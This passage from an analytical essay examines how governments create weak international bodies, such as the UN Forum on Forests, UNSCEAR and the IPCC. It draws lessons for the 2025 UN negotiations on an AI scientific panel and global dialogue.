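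Negotiators then weakened the proposed body. Some countries objected to the name "Council", and it became a forum. Delegates considered calling it "standing" or "open-ended" but settled on "an intergovernmental body". They chose temporary expert groups for scientific advice. Developing countries asked for a global forest fund, but delegates recorded only that they had discussed the idea without reaching consensus. One developed country said it would support only voluntary contributions to the running costs.

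Much of this took place in a closed contact group, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name countries when it reports on closed meetings. Accounts of which delegation refused which word in February 2000 therefore have to come from people who attended, such as Dimitrov.

### Why supporters of a treaty helped to weaken the Forum

Dimitrov said in the interview that governments on both sides cooperated in "eviscerating the institution". Opponents of regulation had obvious reasons to do this, but supporters of a treaty also had at least two.

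The states that wanted a treaty used the forum as leverage. Some would accept no mention of a new forum unless the text also mentioned a treaty. They argued in the contact group that there was no consensus on continuing the dialogue either, and that a forum would not bring action. They also had little reason to strengthen the forum, because a capable one would have made a treaty look less necessary. This last point is an inference from their position, but it fits how they bargained.

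Their other reason was money. Canada, Switzerland and the European Union were leading supporters of a treaty, but at the new body's first session in 2001 they resisted wording on finance, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Session of the UNFF* (2001) shows. The United States took the same side, opposing a paragraph that recognized the importance of finance, technology transfer and training. The paragraph survived only because developing countries insisted on it. The United States also argued that the body's international work should merely support national policies. On these points, governments split according to whether they might have to pay or hoped to receive money.

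### The "within five years" paragraph

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Fourth Session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000) reports that by the last evening, delegates had still not agreed whether to mention a treaty. The closing session opened at midnight on 11 February and soon broke off. When delegates returned at two in the morning, they were still divided over a few words. Canada wanted a reference to developing a legal framework, and the Group of 77 and China opposed the word "develop". A handful of delegations withdrew to a back room while most of the others waited in the hall. At 5:11 the Canadians came out and said the paragraph was settled.

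Under the agreed text, the UN would within five years consider the terms of a possible mandate for "developing" a legal framework, with the aim of recommending them. The disputed word "developing" was still there, but several steps had to come first. Governments could consider the matter and recommend nothing, or recommend terms and never grant the mandate. Even a mandate would only have started negotiations.

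Earth Negotiations Bulletin judged the wording obscure enough for both camps to feel they had succeeded. One delegate joked that lawyers would spend a great deal of public money working out what the negotiators had meant. Canada had been one of the treaty's strongest supporters, and its representative was proud of "achieving what Canada has wanted for so long". These reactions are good evidence that the text helped governments present a deadlock as progress.

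### What the Forum could do and what it did

The UN's Economic and Social Council created the UN Forum on Forests in October 2000. The resolution, whose main parts are reproduced in FAO (2001), gives the new forest arrangement six functions, including promoting earlier proposals, coordinating international organizations, monitoring progress and providing "a forum for continued policy development and dialogue". Dimitrov says that governments made sure the Forum could not formulate or implement forest policy, or fund anyone else's. The resolution describes a slightly broader role, since it mentions both policy development and generating money. But the Forum received no power to bind its members, and its monitoring depended on reports from governments and other organizations.

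His description of its powers is therefore nearly accurate, but he goes too far when he adds that it "could not possibly deliver anything at all". A body without authority over anyone can still publish useful figures or bring agencies together, and some governments wanted this one for that purpose.

The first session, in June 2001, gave an early indication of how governments would treat the promise about a legal framework. In a report for the meeting, the Secretary-General's office had proposed approaches to targets, timetables and monitoring (United Nations, 2001). The European Union, Switzerland and Canada wanted the programme of work to refer to the legal-framework paragraph. China and Brazil objected, and the reference did not appear in the final preamble. The United States, however, joined Canada and others in proposing to put the question on the agenda for the fifth session. This seems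 at odds with the idea that Washington wanted the question dropped, although an agenda item four years away committed it to very little.

At that session in 2005, ministers could not agree on a declaration, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*. The session did produce four broad goals, including reversing the loss of forest cover, and an agreement in principle to negotiate the terms of a voluntary code or understanding. *Summary of the Twenty-First Session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (Ripley, Davenport and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2007 the Forum adopted an instrument that was expressly not legally binding, and that in 2015 governments renamed it and extended the whole arrangement to 2030.

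The Forum still meets, and about 400 people attended its session in May 2026. The secretariat reported there that the world's forest area had shrunk by 40 million hectares in ten years. Countries had spent $84 billion on sustainable forest management in 2023, against an estimated need of $300 billion a year, and voluntary contributions to the Forum's trust fund had been falling since 2024. The secretariat also reported large investments in restoring forests and an increase in the carbon they store. Nobody can tell from these figures what would have happened without the Forum, or with a treaty, which Brazil and others might have ignored or not joined.

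### The Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord

Dimitrov's second case is the Commission on Sustainable Development, which oversaw the forest talks. The General Assembly created it in 1992 to follow up the Rio conference. Its 53 member states met every year to review progress and make non-binding recommendations. At the end of the talks in February 2000, Canada's delegate called the forest process the Commission's most significant accomplishment, although it had ended with a proposal for another non-binding forum. Governments abolished the Commission in 2013 and replaced it with a high-level forum that cannot bind them either.

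The norm of cooperation explains this case better than pre-emption does. Governments had adopted a long, non-binding programme at Rio, and it would have been awkward for them to arrange no follow-up. There was no general treaty on sustainable development for the Commission to displace.

Dimitrov uses "empty institution" and "hollow agreement" interchangeably, so the term covers the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which is a document rather than an organization. In the interview, he says governments had accepted before the climate conference began that it would not produce a binding agreement. Then 119 kings, presidents and prime ministers arrived, and leaving without any text would have been a very public failure. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, settled a short accord. Several countries objected, and the conference only "took note" of it. The accord let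 each country list its own climate pledges and set no penalty for missing them.

The wish to hide failure convincingly explains why leaders wanted a text that week, but it is less clear that the text was empty. It included a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and a promise by rich countries to raise $100 billion a year by 2020. A year later, in Cancún, governments wrote much of this into formal UN decisions, and The Ecopolitics Podcast quotes Dimitrov himself calling those decisions "very substantive".

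### Joining to help and joining to obstruct

None of the three cases shows what any particular member wants. *Does Institutional Proliferation Undermine Cooperation?* (Rowan, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of dissatisfied state. Deepeners think cooperation is moving too slowly and join new institutions to support it. Fragmenters think it is moving too quickly and join to undermine it. A fragmenter can undermine cooperation more from inside a body than from outside, particularly where decisions need every member's consent.

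Rowan tested the idea on 63 climate institutions and the emission targets that states set under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Belonging to climate institutions in general was unrelated to how ambitious a state's targets were, but states in institutions designed to help carry out climate policy tended to have more ambitious targets. Governments with ambitious plans may be the ones that look for practical help, so this does not show that the institutions changed policy. The lack of a general relationship is consistent with a mixture of deepeners and fragmenters, but also with most climate institutions having little effect. Either way, the number of members a body has is a poor measure of how much support it has.

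### Adding public credit to the ten-state example

Dimitrov's argument holds only if governments get some credit for an empty institution from voters, campaigners or other governments. The ten-state example from Barrett's model can show how such credit might affect a treaty. The numbers are again invented, so the example illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

In the original example, a state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and every state gains 1, and the stable agreement has four members. Suppose a state also earns credit worth 3, but only if it signs the treaty and keeps to it. A state that joins then loses 3.5 but gains 1 from its own restraint and 3 in credit. It comes out 0.5 ahead whatever the others do, so all ten join.

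Then the states set up a forum for discussion, and a state outside the treaty earns credit worth 1 for attending. In a treaty of ten, each member gets 10 − 3.5 + 3 = 9.5. A state that left would get 9 from the other nine's restraint and 1 from the forum, a total of 10, so it would leave. The same calculation applies to the next state, and the treaty shrinks until two members remain.

Each of the two members gets 2 − 3.5 + 3 = 1.5 and does better by staying. If one left, the other would get only 0.5 by continuing alone, so it would do better to stop and collect 1 from the forum. The state that left would then also get only 1. An outsider has no reason to join, because it already gets 2 + 1 = 3 and would get 2.5 as a third member.

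| Credit for attending the forum | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from restraint, leaving out credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 65 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 26 |

The full treaty survives if the forum earns very little credit, but collapses once that credit passes 0.5. Beyond that point, membership rises slightly as the credit increases, because a member that gains less by continuing without the others can more believably threaten to stop. The same mechanism made Barrett's results so odd. At 3, the forum earns as much credit as the treaty, and the outcome is the same as if neither earned any. The figure of two therefore deserves little weight. More generally, a modest reward for an easy option can undo a treaty that public pressure would otherwise have held together.

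The result depends heavily on the credit for signing. If it were worth less than 2.5, the ten-member treaty would fail even without a forum, so the forum would not be the cause. The example also assumes that the forum achieves nothing. If its reports helped states restrain their developers at a cost of 2.9 instead of 3.5, all ten would join the treaty again despite the forum's credit of 1. Defenders of light processes are in effect relying on a benefit of this kind.

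### What people want from AI rules

A survey of seven countries suggests that the public would be receptive to government action on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers also showed respondents pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They used respondents' choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

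Average support for regulating AI was strong in every country. Across all seven, a proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. People also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large. They rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that support for regulation is broad and does not depend on a particular design.

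This would help a government that wanted credit for a weak process, because people seem ready to approve of many kinds of action. However, the survey did not ask people about a forum without powers, or whether setting one up would reduce their support for a treaty. Dimitrov's argument depends on that reduction, but people might welcome a UN dialogue on AI and still demand rules.

The national results also suggest that the argument applies to some governments more than others. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The American and Chinese governments, whose countries have the most advanced AI industries, may therefore gain little public support at home by signing a treaty. They would not need a forum to protect them from public pressure, because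 there is little of it, and the drawbacks of a treaty would be enough to explain a refusal. Governments elsewhere, whose citizens want international action but whose companies do not lead the field, have more to gain from being able to point to a UN process.

### How far the evidence supports the theory

Dimitrov judged the bodies in all three of his cases to be empty. These cases can show how governments come to create such a body, but not how often it happens or what makes it likely. Answering those questions would also require cases where talks failed and governments created nothing, and cases where they created a weak body in good faith. If opponents of a treaty proposed a new body just as often in those cases, their proposals would do little to distinguish the empty bodies from the rest.

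Dimitrov limits the concept of an empty institution. Asked about the Paris Agreement, he said it was not clearly empty, because many governments had seriously wanted strong policy and the text obliges them to revise their plans upward every five years. Other writers have used the term less carefully. The Cairo Review (2023) applies it to the yearly UN climate conferences and describes it as covering agreements without substantial, binding commitments. That definition would count almost any soft law as empty, because it leaves out deliberate design, the distinctive part of Dimitrov's idea.

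A simpler explanation of the Forum on Forests is that governments disagreed and had to decide by consensus. Some developing countries refused to consider a treaty without a promise of new money. One developed country replied that it would provide no money until there was a legal agreement. Canada wanted a treaty, India wanted a fund and no treaty, and the United States wanted neither. Little remained after each government had struck out what it could not accept. Dimitrov himself acknowledges this effect, describing in the interview how Saudi Arabia alone kept a map of future water supplies out of a UN climate report in 2007.

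Consensus explains why the Forum is weak, even if nobody planned it that way. It explains less well why governments wanted a Forum at all, and his theory helps with that question. But his three explanations together can fit nearly any outcome. A proposal from a treaty's opponents can be read as pre-emption, backing from its supporters as hiding failure, and backing from everyone else as obedience to a norm. The theory is more useful when applied to one government at a time, with evidence about what that government did.

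Participants' memories are also uncertain evidence of governments' motives. Dimitrov attended the forest talks, and his account of the closed meetings is valuable because few others exist. But his recollection of who supported a permanent forum differs from the record made at the time.

### Four tests of intent

Four questions about the history of a negotiation help to identify governments' motives. The easiest to answer is usually who proposed the body. A proposal from a government that opposes binding rules is a reason for suspicion, especially if it is made while others are trying to open treaty talks. In the forest case, the American proposal fits this description, but the African ministers' support for a forum does not, since their stated objection to a treaty was a lack of funding.

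Which governments cut which powers, and whether the cuts spared them any burden, is more revealing. A government that refuses inspectors may be protecting secrets, and one that refuses a budget may be short of money. Neither reason explains why it would also remove provisions that burden it very little, such as a duty to publish information it already collects. This evidence is often hard to get, because drafts may be public while the names of the delegations that changed them are not, as in the contact group on forests.

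A weak result is better evidence of what governments prefer if they could have chosen a stronger option. Canada's plan for a negotiating committee reached the revised draft of 7 February 2000, so the governments that turned it down chose the weaker option. If nobody had proposed a treaty, the Forum might have been the most that anyone had thought of. But the stronger option has to be realistic. Costa Rica wanted a treaty eventually but admitted that political support was lacking, so it proposed a transitional arrangement.

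Finally, how governments later use the body may show what it is worth to them. At the Forum's first session, a campaign group pointed out that Malaysia and Brazil had recently told an international timber organization that the Forum was the right place to deal with illegal logging. Brazil answered that countries must solve their difficulties in enforcing forest law before they discuss illegal logging. An exchange like this is strong evidence that a government is using one body to avoid action in another, but weaker evidence of what the body's founders intended. Dimitrov thinks that Saudi Arabia or Russia could use even the Paris Agreement as an excuse for weak policies, although many of its negotiators wanted the opposite.

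## What governments wanted from earlier international science panels

When people demand rules on a new danger, governments can ask scientists to assess it first. They did so for radioactive fallout in 1955, for climate change in 1988 and for AI in 2025. The United States promoted the panels on fallout and climate, although rules on nuclear tests or fossil fuels would have restricted it more than most countries. Treaties followed years later in both cases, but it is unclear whether the panels hastened or delayed them.

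### How a panel can serve a government that opposes rules

When the public is alarmed, officials can point to a panel, say that leading scientists are examining the danger, and ask people to wait for the results. A panel also shifts the argument from policy to evidence. When campaigners demand that a government stop an activity, the government has to defend it. When the question becomes how much harm the activity does, scientists will often be unsure and say so, and opponents of rules need only repeat that.

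A government that helps design a science panel can influence what counts as established without anyone falsifying anything. It can narrow the questions, nominate the scientists, supply much of the data or insist on approving the summary. If a committee's mandate covers radiation levels but not weapons policy, its members can do excellent work without saying whether nuclear tests should stop.

Asking for research first may also be the right policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restricting a technology would cost a country $3 billion, and that leaving it unrestricted carries a one-in-five chance of $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so restricting the technology now is not worthwhile. If a study could settle whether the danger was real, the country would impose the restriction only in the one case in five where it was, at an expected cost of $0.6 billion. The study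 would then be worth $1.4 billion, less any harm done while it is under way. But that value depends entirely on the chance that the findings will change the decision. A government that would refuse the restriction whatever the scientists found gains only time and a calmer public. So it matters whether a government says beforehand what finding would change its policy.

### The fallout scare and two proposals for a UN study

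On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat. The crew fell ill and one man later died. On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests.

The American government opposed a moratorium on nuclear tests well before the UN had a committee on the subject. In November 1954 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, persuaded the French premier not to propose one in a speech to the General Assembly. In February 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw nothing to gain from a ban on hydrogen bomb tests outside a wider disarmament agreement. Some British officials saw a use for a symbolic offer. In October 1954 the diplomat Harold Caccia suggested proposing a moratorium to the Soviet Union because he expected Moscow to refuse, which would give the West a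 propaganda advantage. The Americans decided against it.

Scientists who worried about the nuclear tests wanted a UN study too. In March 1955, the Federation of American Scientists asked the US government to support a UN commission on the dangers of test explosions (*FAS Proposes Study*, 1955). The commission would measure contamination, evaluate expert opinion on the effects on health and heredity, and establish an agreed danger threshold. Such a threshold would have linked the research to policy, because everyone would have known in advance how much fallout was too much.

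Three months later Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, announced a different plan, under which the UN would pool and publish data from national studies. Lodge repeated the US Atomic Energy Commission's view that testing was no threat to health, and said regular publication could "set at rest unjustified fears". The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the announcement but asked for an international panel to evaluate the information as well as collect it.

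### The debate of November 1955

The United States and seven other governments then put a draft resolution to the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that deals with disarmament. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) records that India's delegate, Krishna Menon, drew attention to the American memorandum introducing the subject. Before the proposed research had begun, the memorandum asserted that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing does not constitute a threat to human health".

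Delegates then argued mostly about how much the committee could do. The Soviet Union wanted the Assembly to take a position on ending test explosions, and India supported an Indonesian and Syrian amendment on the subject. Britain's delegate, Pierson Dixon, replied that military questions were "quite out of place". The Americans said a ban on atomic weapons was a matter for the UN's Disarmament Commission.

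India also wanted the committee to collectively evaluate the reports it received. Dixon opposed this because even the geneticists of a single country could hardly agree, and said that the first task was to "elicit the facts". The committee would judge only how useful each national report was. Dixon's concern about the geneticists was reasonable, but the restriction also made the committee less likely to produce a verdict on testing.

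Other delegates agreed that research should come first. Brazil wanted more facts before anyone drew conclusions. According to UN General Assembly records, at an earlier meeting Australia saw no apparent cause for alarm but called for a worldwide research effort. Waiting for the results would have delayed a decision on tests unreasonably, because Australia itself said a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects of artificial radiation.

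The sponsors compromised. The United States and Britain had insisted on 11 members to keep the committee compact, but Latin American governments pressed for four more, and the committee began work with 15. The sponsors also accepted India's demand for a yearly report. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 3 December 1955, according to its *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955). The resolution created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR).

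The exchanges are good evidence that the United States and Britain wanted to keep a test ban out of the committee's work. The Soviet Union was not a disinterested critic, since it tested a powerful new hydrogen bomb on 22 November, less than three weeks after its delegate had demanded an end to test explosions.

### Whether the committee helped to put off a test ban

Several historians of science think that calming the public was a large part of UNSCEAR's purpose. Soraya Boudia argues that political leaders used international expertise on radiation to restore public trust, and that UNSCEAR helped delay the test ban that activists wanted. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, describes diplomatic strategies for controlling the committee's scientific debate and its public image. Governments also had a military interest in the data. The superpowers had built their first radiation monitoring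 networks for military surveillance, since fallout can be analysed to learn about the bomb that produced it.

Jacob Hamblin has made a related argument about the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 study of radiation. He found that the study, which had a reputation for complete independence, came out of careful negotiation between the academy's scientists, the Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's Medical Research Council.

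American officials used science to turn down negotiations. In June 1956 the British government proposed announcing that it was ready to open talks on limiting nuclear tests. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, June 6, 1956* (1956), Dulles told the British ambassador that the United States disliked the idea, and that he understood testing could continue indefinitely at the present rate without any danger to humanity from radiation. UNSCEAR had held its first session only that March and had published no findings, so Dulles must have been relying on other advice.

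This makes it difficult to show that the committee caused a delay. Washington had refused a separate ban in 1954 and 1955 and would probably have kept refusing without the committee. More plausibly, the committee made the refusal easier to maintain for two or three years, because governments could say that the UN was studying the matter.

### The 1958 report and the 1963 treaty

By May 1958 the committee had become a problem for the US government, which had proposed it. In a secret State Department telegram, *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, Lodge warned Washington that the committee's report would probably increase opposition to nuclear tests. The report attributed far more radiation to medical and natural sources than to fallout, but Lodge expected the public to object to any danger from tests, however small. On the most pessimistic assumptions, the draft estimated 2,000 to 30,000 leukaemia cases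 and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects a year if tests continued. Lodge acknowledged that few of the facts were new, but thought the UN's name would bring them worldwide attention.

Lodge was most concerned about a paragraph in the conclusions that listed ending contamination by nuclear explosions among the steps that would benefit human health. The State Department thought a Belgian draft of the paragraph was the best wording the United States could get. Lodge advised that if the government was moving towards suspending tests, it should announce this before the report appeared.

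A US State Department record cites a warning from the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers that public unease was bringing the country close to a crisis over nuclear testing. In the department's *Memorandum of Conversation between John Foster Dulles and Strauss*, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Dulles that the government might be able to promise that future tests would produce no fallout.

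Delegates used the finished report much as Lodge had predicted. When the Assembly debated a halt to tests that November, supporters of a halt cited the report's conclusion as a reason for urgency, UN General Assembly records show. The two superpowers read the report differently, and each could find support in it. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958), the Soviet delegate calculated that tests at the current rate could cause 3.75 million cases of cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation, while the American delegate stressed the "wide margins of uncertainty" and called for more research.

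The limits that governments set in 1955 also affected the committee's conclusions. The Soviet Union proposed a more forthright paragraph on ending tests, but the majority rejected it. Sweden's delegate explained that the members agreed on the science and were divided mainly over the committee's terms of reference. Yet neither superpower wanted a stronger committee afterwards. The UN Secretary-General's office had raised the possibility of an international monitoring service and laboratory. The Soviet Union opposed giving the committee such functions, and the United States supported a resolution that left its mandate unchanged.

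The three nuclear powers opened talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and stopped testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. They initialled a treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963 and signed it eleven days later (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Defenders of the committee give it some of the credit for the treaty. *UNSCEAR*, an article from the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, describes the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports as the scientific grounds on which governments negotiated. The treaty's terms make this plausible. It stopped the tests that spread most fallout but let the nuclear powers keep testing underground, so it addressed the health concerns much better than it slowed the arms race. But governments also had a practical reason to leave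 out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect without inspectors. The 1962 Cuban missile crisis also gave both sides a reason to agree. The reports probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much.

### Why the United States wanted an intergovernmental climate panel

In October 1985 scientists from several countries met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that the next century could bring a larger temperature rise than any in human history. They attended as individuals, not as government delegates. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), wanted a climate convention and wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action. In 1986 UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientific bodies set up a six-member advisory group on greenhouse gases. One of its members, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin,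 later recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle".

According to Agrawala's *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997), American agencies wanted different things when they discussed Tolba's letter.

The Department of Energy objected to using the Villach report as the basis for a convention because it was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects rivalry played a part, since the department had its own climate assessment and had been competing with the Villach organizers for some of the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a convention but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first, to settle the contested science.

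US officials compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. The members of an intergovernmental body are states, which send delegates and nominate experts, so the Department of Energy got the official experts it wanted. The White House could "buy time". The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department got a process that could make a convention more likely by involving other governments from the beginning. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, also describes Washington's support for the panel as a first step.

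The United States also wanted to limit Tolba's influence. In Agrawala's account, Tolba had alienated some of the United States' Latin American allies during the ozone negotiations, and American officials did not want UNEP to run the climate issue alone. They proposed that UNEP share responsibility for it with the WMO, whose executive council asked for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) held its first session in November 1988.

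Pressure from a UN official for a treaty and disagreement inside one government explain the panel better than the two events people often cite. Those are the hot American summer of 1988 and a conference in Toronto that June, which called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions. The WMO's decision came a year before either, so the panel was less a response to public alarm than UNSCEAR had been.

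Governments probably also wanted control. Skodvin notes in *Origin and Design* that there was no separate political forum for climate negotiations in 1988, so early policy discussions took place inside the panel. The United States chaired the working group on responses to climate change, and reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic measures were effective and that further action was not urgent. A review of climate governance research published by Open Philanthropy describes the panel's creation as a way to "reassert governmental control" over a process that UNEP and activist scientists had been leading. But Skodvin suggests that having a separate group for political argument may have protected the scientific one.

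### How governments approve a climate report line by line

Experts write the chapters of an IPCC report and revise them after two rounds of review, the first by other experts and the second by governments and experts together. For the second assessment, in 1995, about 700 experts from 58 countries joined the first round for one working group alone. The authors also write a summary for policymakers, which government delegates review sentence by sentence at a plenary session. A sentence stays in only if nobody maintains an objection. Governments do not approve the chapters sentence by sentence. They approved the first summaries in 1990 and made the procedure a formal rule in June 1993.

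Agrawala describes how governments press for different wording in the summary. Small island states want stronger statements about the danger, while oil exporters prefer an emphasis on uncertainty and on gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries want the summary to stress that rich countries produced most past emissions, and rich countries prefer to stress developing countries' future emissions. All of these points may be accurate, so delegates can slant a summary without adding anything false.

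The consensus rule lets one or two governments hold up a whole session or dilute its text, so the conclusions are often cautious. Agrawala calls them "least common denominator" conclusions. The 1990 meeting in Sundsvall, Sweden, ended a day late, at four in the morning. A British diplomat recalled that most delegates had left their seats to "gather on the front podium and shout at each other".

Line-by-line approval also takes time, though it accounts for only part of the six or seven years an IPCC assessment now takes. Writing and reviewing thousands of pages takes much longer than the final approval session.

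Caution sometimes improved the science. At a 1987 meeting in Bellagio, Italy, experts proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala considers the IPCC's more modest conclusions easier to defend, because the evidence for a general limit was weak and deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement. Delegates could also object for good reasons. In July 1995, a working group's report failed to win approval after its authors valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Agrawala blames poor supervision of how the authors handled reviewers' comments.

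In return, governments accept the findings more readily. A delegation that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in treaty negotiations. Jean Ripert, who chaired the talks on the climate convention, told Agrawala that because the panel was intergovernmental, many officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. Bolin, the panel's first chairman, had argued that developing countries would not trust an assessment unless their own scientists and policymakers took part in it. In 1988, 14 countries from outside the OECD, the group of mostly rich economies, attended plenary sessions. The number rose to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995.

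A plenary is the only place where some of these governments can openly ask whether the authors considered their experts' comments. Agrawala therefore wanted to keep government approval but let a large majority adopt the summary, so that one or two states could no longer block it.

### From the first climate report to the Kyoto Protocol

The IPCC approved its first assessment in August 1990. That December the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention, which moved the political bargaining from the panel to the committee. Governments signed the convention at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. The convention set a general aim and required countries to report, but it put no binding limits on any country's emissions.

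In December 1997, two years after the IPCC's second assessment, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for rich countries. It entered into force in February 2005, after Russia ratified it. The United States, which had first proposed an intergovernmental panel, signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, and so avoided the limits.

| | Nuclear tests | Climate change |
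|---|---|---|
| Early call for an agreement | Nehru, April 1954 | UNEP, 1985 |
| Governments create the panel | December 1955 | 1988 |
| First full report | 1958 | August 1990 |
| General convention | None | Signed June 1992 |
| First treaty with specific limits | Signed August 1963 | Adopted December 1997 |
| Limits in force | October 1963 | February 2005 |
| Time from panel to limits | About 8 years | About 16 years |

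These intervals do not measure how long the panels delayed action, because nobody knows what governments would have done without them. Agrawala considers whether governments could have signed a basic climate convention straight after Villach. The evidence was at least as strong as it had been for the ozone convention. But the ozone and acid rain treaties had each begun with the support of a coalition of influential governments, and climate change had no such coalition in 1985. If Ripert is right, the panel helped to create that support. It could then have first given the White House the delay it wanted and later helped prepare for a convention, as the State Department wanted.

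UNSCEAR and the IPCC show that a panel can succeed even if some of its founders wanted delay. But two cases, like Dimitrov's three, are too few to show how often other such panels succeed, and these two are famous partly because treaties followed. The United States also had a leading part in both, so their histories are better evidence about American politics than about what governments in general want.

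Both panels also dealt with physical quantities that independent scientists could measure, such as strontium-90 in soil or carbon dioxide in the air. AI has no comparable single measure, and companies hold much of the evidence about the most capable systems. An AI panel may therefore find it harder to surprise its founders as UNSCEAR did.

### How much control governments should have over the AI Panel

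In March 2025 the diplomats leading the UN talks on an AI panel circulated a first draft with two committees. One would have 20 experts. The other would be an advisory committee of 40 people, elected by the General Assembly but serving in their personal capacity.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a University of Oxford white paper, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended giving governments a more direct role. The 40 seats would go to states, which would be expected to include the leading AI countries. These states would form a council that approves the experts and the yearly report. The experts would have no current ties to government or industry, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to amend it. A state that disagreed could add a dissenting footnote.

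The voting rule was meant to avoid the main weakness of the IPCC's procedure. Changing a sentence would take 27 of the 40 votes, so an oil exporter or a country with a large AI company could not weaken the text alone. Morse and colleagues argued that a yearly report on a fast-moving technology could not wait for consensus, but that governments would publicize and use it more if they had endorsed it.

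The plan would still have given governments considerable power. The whole report would also have needed a two-thirds vote, so any 14 members could have blocked it, and they could have used that threat to bargain over passages they lacked the votes to amend. If the vote had come close to the Global Dialogue, the experts might have given way rather than arrive without an approved report.

The Assembly rejected this kind of control: under resolution 79/325, no council of states approves what the Panel's experts write. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance. Rich countries "fervently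 opposed" any channel for government influence.

In the 1980s the United States insisted on bringing governments into climate assessment. The developing countries' position in 2025 is close to Bolin's argument about trust, since a country with few AI researchers may fear that other countries' experts will define the problem. Rich countries may have wanted to protect the science from political interference. They may also have expected their own researchers to influence an independent panel, or have been content with findings that no government had to endorse. Oweke describes the positions of blocs, so this account cannot show which motive any particular government had.

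Without an approval procedure, the Panel can report every year and state conclusions that some governments dislike. But a government can more easily dismiss a finding it took no part in approving. Oweke argues that scientific panels need both credibility with scientists and legitimacy with governments, and that complete isolation from governments can make their findings irrelevant to policy.

Governments agreed more readily that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, although four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American ones. They could not agree on detailed working principles, and according to Oweke they settled for a vague resolution. In the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, reviews and disagreements. The AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out such rules themselves, so they can invite governments to comment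 on drafts without giving any of them a veto.

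## What states have said and voted for on AI at the UN

The negotiations over the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue began in January 2025. The co-facilitators, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, ran the negotiations, wrote the drafts and looked for wording every delegation could accept. According to the timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, they issued the first full text, the zero draft, on 19 March and four revisions between May and July. The drafts are public, but most of what delegations said about them is not.

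### From the zero draft to resolution 79/325

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the operative paragraphs of the zero draft with its own comments. Under that draft, the Panel would have assessed the "capabilities" of AI as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, and looked for biases in AI models. A committee of its experts would have chosen the research areas, and a secretariat would have drawn on three named UN bodies. The operative paragraphs did not forbid recommendations, exclude military AI or require the UN to work within existing resources.

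All three limits appeared on 4 June, in the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The co-facilitators inserted the word "non-prescriptive", restricted the bodies to the non-military domain and removed the names of the agencies that would have staffed the secretariat. The third revision made the military exclusion explicit.

The loss of the word "capabilities" has mattered less than it might seem, because the Panel evidently treats capabilities as part of risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the Panel's first report, presented in July 2026, which included an estimate that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

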